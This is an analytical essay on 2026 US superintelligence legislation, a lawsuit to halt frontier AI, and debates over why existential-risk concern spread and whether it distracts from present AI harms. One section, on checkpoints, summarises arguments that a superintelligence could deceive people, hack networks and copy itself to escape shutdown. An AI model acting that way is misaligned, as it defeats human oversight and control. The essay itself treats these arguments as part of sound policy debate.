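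Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that this part of the bill would outlaw models that companies already use. Any one of six listed traits is enough, and one of them is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors had said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because the company used AI in its research. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "greatly" does not qualify "automate".

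This is a strong objection to the wording. Sanders and Casar could answer that they mean to stop the process early, since a ban that took effect only once a superintelligence existed would come too late. Casar has since called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. But the bill would also let companies apply for a charter to develop advanced AI after the pause, and it is hard to think of an advanced model that could not deceive anyone or speed up AI research. If the ban on precursors applied as written, the new department might have almost nothing to license. The sponsors' summary also mentions supervising the "removal" of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that they expect some systems to be repaired and kept.

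Reason also objects that the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so under a ban on *developing* such systems, someone might commit the offence before testing could reveal it. Requiring developers to stop and report a trait when they find it would avoid much of this problem.

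Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, but describes it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the Kill Switch Act, praised the bill's sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach".

Some opponents told Casar that the United States should not pause without an international agreement, which the bill would direct the government to seek. In 2016 Scherer thought a comprehensive AI treaty was unlikely unless countries first had their own rules or strongly agreed that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. If Scherer was right, countries that wait for a treaty before passing any national rules could wait indefinitely.

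All three bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass them first. For the next Congress, Casar has already proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that some Republicans might support. A narrower bill would not have to define superintelligence, but its drafters would need to define self-improvement. According to Reason, the present text uses that term once without defining it.

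### The suit to halt frontier development

Rather than wait for Congress, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November 2026, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

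The suit avoids the main weakness of liability because it seeks a court order before a catastrophe rather than damages after one. But under California's main unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have already lost money or property, which is a problem when the harm they fear is in the future. The leaders' warnings are good evidence that the companies knew of a danger, but they do not prove that training any particular model is unlawful. The companies can also point out that California legislators considered catastrophic risk in 2025 and chose to require disclosure rather than impose a ban.

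Scherer thought that legislatures should decide how much risk the public must accept, because voters can remove their members, and that courts were better at assigning responsibility for harm that had already happened. The non-profits are asking a judge to decide how much risk is acceptable. A judge who agreed would also have to decide which models the order covered, and might borrow a computing threshold from existing law. SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure, so the choice between them could determine whether a given model was legal to build.

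## Why the topic took hold, and whether it displaces other concerns

People have offered at least five explanations for how discussion of superintelligence spread from a few mailing lists to a bill in the US Senate. The explanations differ on when interest should have grown and who should have changed their minds, so evidence with known dates can count for or against each one.

| Explanation | When interest should grow | Who should change their minds |
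|---|---|---|
| The arguments persuaded people | Soon after writers state them clearly | Readers, including sceptics with no stake in the answer |
| Famous people lent the topic standing | As soon as they speak | Journalists, officials and others who cannot judge the arguments themselves |
| Donors and organisations built a field | A few years after the money arrives | Students, young researchers and policy staff |
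| Companies gained from talk of powerful AI | Once companies have AI to sell or regulation to fear | Executives, then the politicians who listen to them |
| AI progress made the premises credible | Soon after impressive new systems appear | AI researchers who already knew the arguments |

### Arguments and famous endorsers

The timing suggests that the arguments were not the main reason the topic took hold. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had published the main ones by 2008, but hardly anyone outside their circle took much notice for the next six years. Field's 2025 survey also found that a passage by Russell changed readers' views no more than a news story that never mentioned extinction.

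Individual cases fit this explanation better. Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, two months before he compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million for safety research. Karnofsky published his objections to the Singularity Institute in 2012 and had made the subject a priority for his donors by 2016. The arguments may have persuaded only a few people, but some of them had a lot of money or a large audience.

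Famous endorsers brought press coverage in 2014 and 2015. Officials were harder to persuade, as the White House report of 2016 showed, but in 2023 they responded to warnings within months. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about a "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament that September, less than four months after the Center for AI Safety published it.

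The people who endorsed these concerns in 2023 knew far more about AI than those who did so in 2014. But by then officials had also seen ChatGPT, so it is hard to tell whether the endorsers' better credentials or the better technology impressed them. The endorsers' fame also does not explain why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

### Donors and the "epistemic culture" of AI safety

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, argues that people from effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (which stresses the interests of future generations) and the study of existential risk now form a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed, who studies technology and society, kept meeting this tightly knit group at AI events while she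 was a graduate student at Berkeley. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving the group large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to know what effect the money would have.

Their method was ethnographic. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they observed forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They identified four mechanisms that keep the community going:

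- **Online communities.** Newcomers pick up the ideas and vocabulary on web forums, and career advisers steer them towards jobs in AI safety.
- **Forecasting.** Members turn their expectations about AI into dates and probabilities, which outsiders can quote.
- **Research papers.** Members circulate much of their technical work on their own forums, where other members judge it.
- **Prizes.** Donors pay people, including outsiders, to work on questions that the community considers important.

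Beckstead, who helped run the Future Fund, announced prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million in September 2022 for work that bore on the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. The competition drew outsiders into the subject, as Ahmed and her colleagues would expect, but it also offered large prizes to anyone who could show the donors that they were wrong. After FTX went bankrupt that November, Beckstead wrote that the fund would probably never pay the prizes.

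Ahmed found that some people took the money without adopting the ideas. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), she told Hendrix that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves a term off from teaching and never looked into what the donor believed.

The study describes how beliefs spread, not whether they are true. Climate scientists also have forums, forecasts and prizes, and that doesn't make their conclusions false. The study's most useful warning is about what *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* calls monoculture. If the forecasters, researchers and prize judges have all read the same books, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly argues that the field avoided academia's problems by building its own institutions, but perhaps lost some of academia's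 strengths.

These are some of the largest gifts:

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | $10 million |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, then a non-profit | $30 million |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | $55 million |
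| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum | Future of Life Institute | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million |
| First half of 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Many projects, not all about AI | About $130 million |

All of this money came after Bostrom's book, so it cannot have caused the first wave of attention in 2014. Smaller gifts helped cause that wave by paying for Bostrom and Yudkowsky to write. The larger sums better explain why so many trained people were available when governments began asking for advice in 2023. Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue in which Ahmed's study appeared, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships that place staff in Congress.

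How much influence this brings is unclear, according to *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024). Its example is a plan for AI policy that a group of US senators published in May 2024. The plan had a section on guarding against AI risks but made headlines for its emphasis on innovation.

The collapse of FTX provided a test of the funding explanation. Ahmed had asked her colleagues why their study would matter if the whole community dissolved within a year. Instead, the community grew faster than ever after losing one of its biggest donors. This suggests that money was no longer the main limit on its growth. The evidence is weak, however, because Open Philanthropy kept giving and OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed.

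### What the companies stood to gain

The Wire Science asks why the people who build and sell AI are leading the warnings about it. One of its answers is that a company gives up far less by pointing to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm its products already do. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that talk of doomsday makes AI seem all-powerful, which encourages countries to race to develop it and investors to fund it. The editorial also said that such talk lets a few executives dominate the debate on regulation.

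The concern, however, is older than the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes Wiener's 1960 warning about "the dominance of the machine". The Singularity Institute dates from 2000, while DeepMind dates from 2010, OpenAI from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021.

Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the AI safety movement who spent ten years in it, agrees about the order of events. Torres told Hendrix that two of DeepMind's founders started the company because they had come to believe superintelligence would be the most important event in history. By Torres's account, the profit motive explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AI laboratories, but at most half of why the laboratories exist.

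The companies did not invent the worry, but they may have found it useful, though the evidence on this is mixed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) points out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. It also cites a whistleblower complaint that OpenAI used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety, which would be odd if the company wanted to advertise the danger. Some prominent sceptics, including LeCun and Nick Clegg at Meta, have also worked for large AI companies.

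Executives who hoped that talk of extinction would bring only light regulation have also been disappointed. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. But two years later the companies face a bill that would ban superintelligence and a lawsuit that quotes their leaders' warnings.

The claim that alarm about AI drove investment is harder to dismiss. Funding for generative AI reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT caused both the investment and the alarm, which is a simpler explanation than the alarm causing the investment. Still, founders may make a product sound more valuable by saying it could end the world.

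### What progress in AI changed

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) divides the case for existential risk into three claims: a machine could far surpass people in the abilities needed to take over the world, developers could build one fairly soon, and its goals may differ from ours unless developers take great care. A more capable chatbot bears mainly on the second claim, about how soon such a machine could be built.

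Estimates of when AI would transform the world have moved earlier. In 2020, the most detailed forecast available, by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, gave a median date about three decades away. By 2024, Häggström reports, estimates were often below ten years, especially in and around the leading laboratories.

The people who changed their minds also fit this explanation. Hinton changed his view mainly on how soon machines would outthink people. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In 2016 he asked whether people wouldn't just notice a dangerous AI and turn the computers off. In 2023 he called AI an existential risk, though he was thinking mainly of malicious use.

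Progress in AI explains the interest in 2014 much less well, because no AI system could hold a sensible conversation then. Progress also did not convince everyone. LeCun saw the same results as Hinton and drew the opposite conclusion. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that a House of Lords committee still found apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

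Progress made advanced AI seem close, but it did not determine which risks people would worry about. Many people who tried ChatGPT worried only about jobs, cheating and fake news. Writers and donors had spent two decades developing the case for worrying about superintelligence, and it already had a vocabulary, a reading list and experts who could brief a minister. Without that work, governments would probably have responded to ChatGPT with rules on copyright and disinformation. ChatGPT mattered too, because the organisations working on superintelligence risk would probably still be small if it had not been released.

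### The distraction objection

Many researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and loss of privacy, regret that the topic took hold at all. Their objection has three steps:

1. Legislators, funders, researchers and the public can attend to only a limited number of AI problems at a time.
2. Existential risk takes up a good deal of that attention.
3. The harms that AI already does therefore get less attention than they otherwise would.

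This objection predates ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) quotes an academic who found the stories in Bostrom's and Tegmark's books wonderful and thought they made the subject easy to talk about, whether or not it was the greatest risk.

AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give one of the fullest statements of the objection in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). Blaise Agüera y Arcas is also a vice president at Google. The researchers argue that a government can pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many dangers. They add that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole debate can fix on one subject.

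Their best examples are policies that could reduce one kind of risk while making another worse. A rule against publishing AI models might help stop a rogue system from spreading, but it would also make models harder for outsiders to inspect and could protect the monopolies of large companies. Swoboda and colleagues, who mostly reject the objection, add the example of cleaning racist and abusive material out of training data, which matters a great deal for present harms but may do nothing to prevent a takeover.

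Fairness strengthens the objection. AI's existing harms often fall on people with little power, such as those misidentified by facial recognition. If society deals with speculative dangers first, these people have to wait again. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this "deferred justice".

Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God. If extinction is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every other problem. This is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons that way, but one can argue for prioritising extinction risk without assuming infinite harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, not counting future generations. At one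 in a million, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, and many present harms would come first. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the probability, which Richards and colleagues consider extremely low.

In July 2023, some skeptics of superintelligence risk suspected that most AI researchers secretly agreed with them, since anyone who really believed in the danger would want to stop the research or control it like nuclear weapons. That was reasonable at the time, but two years later Hinton and Bengio called for such a prohibition on superintelligence.

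The objection also depends on the unstated assumption that attention taken from existential risk would go to present harms. Some of it might go elsewhere. If the British government had not feared a loss of control in 2023, it might have held a summit on bias and surveillance, but it might well have held one on economic growth.

### Häggström's reply

Häggström replies that critics who say existential risk draws attention away from present harms assume that total attention is fixed, without checking whether it is. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on the risks of AI, 40 about existential risk and 60 about present harms, and the number about existential risk rises to 70. If the total stays at 100, the number about present harms falls to 30. If concern about existential risk makes editors more interested in AI generally and the total rises to 140, the number about present harms rises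 to 70.

He cites two early attempts to find out which happens. Erich Grunewald looked at several measures of interest in AI ethics after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that this interest had grown substantially by the end of the year. His evidence included Google searches and the funding of AI ethics organisations, according to Swoboda and colleagues. In an experiment, Daniel Friedrich found that people who had read about AI safety became more willing to support work on problems in AI ethics.

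Häggström admits neither study settles the matter. ChatGPT was spreading during the same months and would have raised interest in every kind of AI risk. A critic could also argue that growth is the wrong measure. In the example with 140 articles, the number of articles on present harms rises by 10 but their share falls from 60% to 50%, and nobody knows how much the number would have risen without the extinction debate.

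### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, report the largest direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

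One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style the same, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be. If existential risk distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have worried less about those harms than the control group did.

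| Effect of reading about existential risk on | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's perceived ability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's perceived ability to cause immediate harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Perceived impact of immediate harms (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Perceived likelihood of immediate harms (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

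The significance labels account for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only the 0.42-point fall supports the distraction objection, and it did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about the objection, which concerns scarce resources. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a minister with time for only one bill has to choose. The experiments also fixed what people read, so they could not show whether editors who print more about extinction print less about surveillance. They did not test legislators or funders, or the effect of years of such headlines. Emma Hoes put the result more carefully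 than the paper's title does when she told the University of Zurich that the debate about long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work in campaigning and policy, give another reason to doubt that fear of extinction displaces the public's other concerns. They find that messages about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If they are right, any displacement is more likely among officials and donors than among the public.

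### Human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues set out to examine carefully the popular objections to existential risk, which academic journals rarely do. One coauthor, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. They reject as largely unsupported the objection that existential risk distracts from present harms. As signs that politicians still put present harms first, they cite the deepfake laws that California governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024 and his veto of SB 1047. That evidence is now out of date, because Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk a year later. Still, California has now legislated on both deepfakes and catastrophic risk, so it has not obviously neglected either.

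Another objection is that AI becomes dangerous only when people are careless, greedy or malicious, so society should work on those failings, which it has reason to do anyway, and need not spend much on scenarios about superintelligence. The paper argues that this is incomplete, because many research teams might each act sensibly and others could still combine their results into something dangerous. If that also counts as a human failing, the objection becomes trivial, because every accident with any technology would count too, and advice to reduce human failings would give no practical guidance. To learn which failings matter most, someone would have to study the extreme scenarios.

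The remaining objection is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one". Richards and colleagues describe several later chances. They argue that an AI would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy, because it depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. They also argue that it could not use weapons of mass destruction unless someone gave it control of them.

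Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail, because a superintelligence could earn money, deceive people, break into military networks and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence, so it will not persuade a reader who doubts that such a machine is possible. Swoboda and colleagues' doubts about the earlier checkpoint don't depend on superintelligence being possible. To avoid building a dangerous system, developers must recognise it in advance and then all agree to stop, and no leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in the 2023 open letter. The July 2026 incident adds a simpler worry, that developers may not notice the danger in time.

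Depending on human workers would give a machine a reason to keep some people alive, at least for a time, but not a reason to obey them.

### What the academic papers leave out

Bareis and colleagues criticise the literature on existential risk for what it ignores. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 results. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant papers, 81 papers remained, and at least two of the three researchers read each one.

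Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humanity and judge its progress by games and benchmarks. A considerable number link the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness, usually without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Many also put a probability or a date on catastrophe, and they think such numbers give guesses an "aura of perceived objectivity". Almost none discuss the chips, electricity, money and political decisions on which AI depends, or who owns the infrastructure. One exception compares the danger to an existing corporate market that manipulates individuals to earn a return on capital.

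The point about consciousness is a fair criticism of papers that rely on it, but Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments do not depend on consciousness. Bareis and colleagues' sample also leaves out the books, blog posts and reports in which much of the debate took place, as they partly acknowledge.

Their complaint about infrastructure is the most valuable part of the review, because a writer who ignores infrastructure may exaggerate the danger and overlook the most practical way to limit it. Shortages of chips and power could slow an intelligence explosion, as Chollet's argument about bottlenecks suggests. Dependence on a few factories and huge data centres would also help governments enforce a ban, as Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords.

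Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are "wishful worries" which policymakers should not prioritise. But their review of 81 papers can show only that researchers argued badly or left things out, not that the outcome those researchers feared is improbable. Bareis and colleagues also assert that attention to one future inevitably takes resources from another, which is the claim Häggström wanted someone to test. Some of their political claims are puzzling too. For example, they say that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped bring existential risk to the centre of US policy, although Andreessen is among the best-known opponents of AI safety regulation.

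### AI ethics, AI safety and the accelerationists

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked in 2022 that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other", like the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Häggström expected equal hostility on both sides, but he found that nearly all the calls for the other side to be quiet came from AI ethics. Safety researchers did sometimes say that their problem was more important. Häggström works mainly on safety himself, which is a reason for some caution about his impression.

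Roytburg and Miller measured the gap between safety and ethics research. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on either subject from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and only 609 covered both. They report that 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and that 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the links between the fields.

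The two fields may be less separate than this sounds, because about half of the authors with at least two papers used terms from both. The near-equal totals also don't indicate that safety has displaced ethics at these conferences. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) suggests that the two fields also grew together outside the conferences, since Russell's centre at Berkeley opened in 2016 and the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, opened in 2017.

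People also disagree about what "AI safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simple view that it covers any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. On that view, work on biased algorithms is part of AI safety, so AI safety cannot be a separate field that distracts from it. But they find that many safety researchers and organisations talk as if the field were narrower.

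Some of the hostility concerns the origins of AI safety. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL, and trace some of these movements' ideas to eugenics. They think safety researchers share a utopian project with the companies racing to build superintelligence, and will join the race once they believe alignment is solved. Häggström concedes that this view has some support, since the heads of the laboratories signed the extinction statement and kept racing. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton unfairly. They reported his view that superintelligence is a graver threat than discrimination, but cut the end of the sentence, where he said that discrimination is happening now and needs urgent action.

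Häggström sees accelerationists such as Andreessen as the natural opponents of both AI ethics and AI safety. Accelerationists fear that regulation will slow AI down and deprive humanity of its benefits. Häggström wants ethics and safety researchers to unite against them, and suggests that safety researchers could help by talking less about distant generations and more about people alive today. He also speculates that some ethicists dismiss extinction risk because it does not fit a view of society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. This is the weakest part of his essay, as he partly admits, because explaining why people hold a view does not show that the view is wrong.

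The alliance has a practical basis. The blogger Scott Alexander observed after ChatGPT's release that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it face the same obstacle, which is that the companies do not know how to control their systems. Roytburg and Miller add that ethicists who want transparent decisions and safety researchers who want to see inside a model are working on closely related problems. But better control would not satisfy both sides, because it could also make a system more reliable at harmful tasks its owner chooses, such as helping a police force track innocent people.
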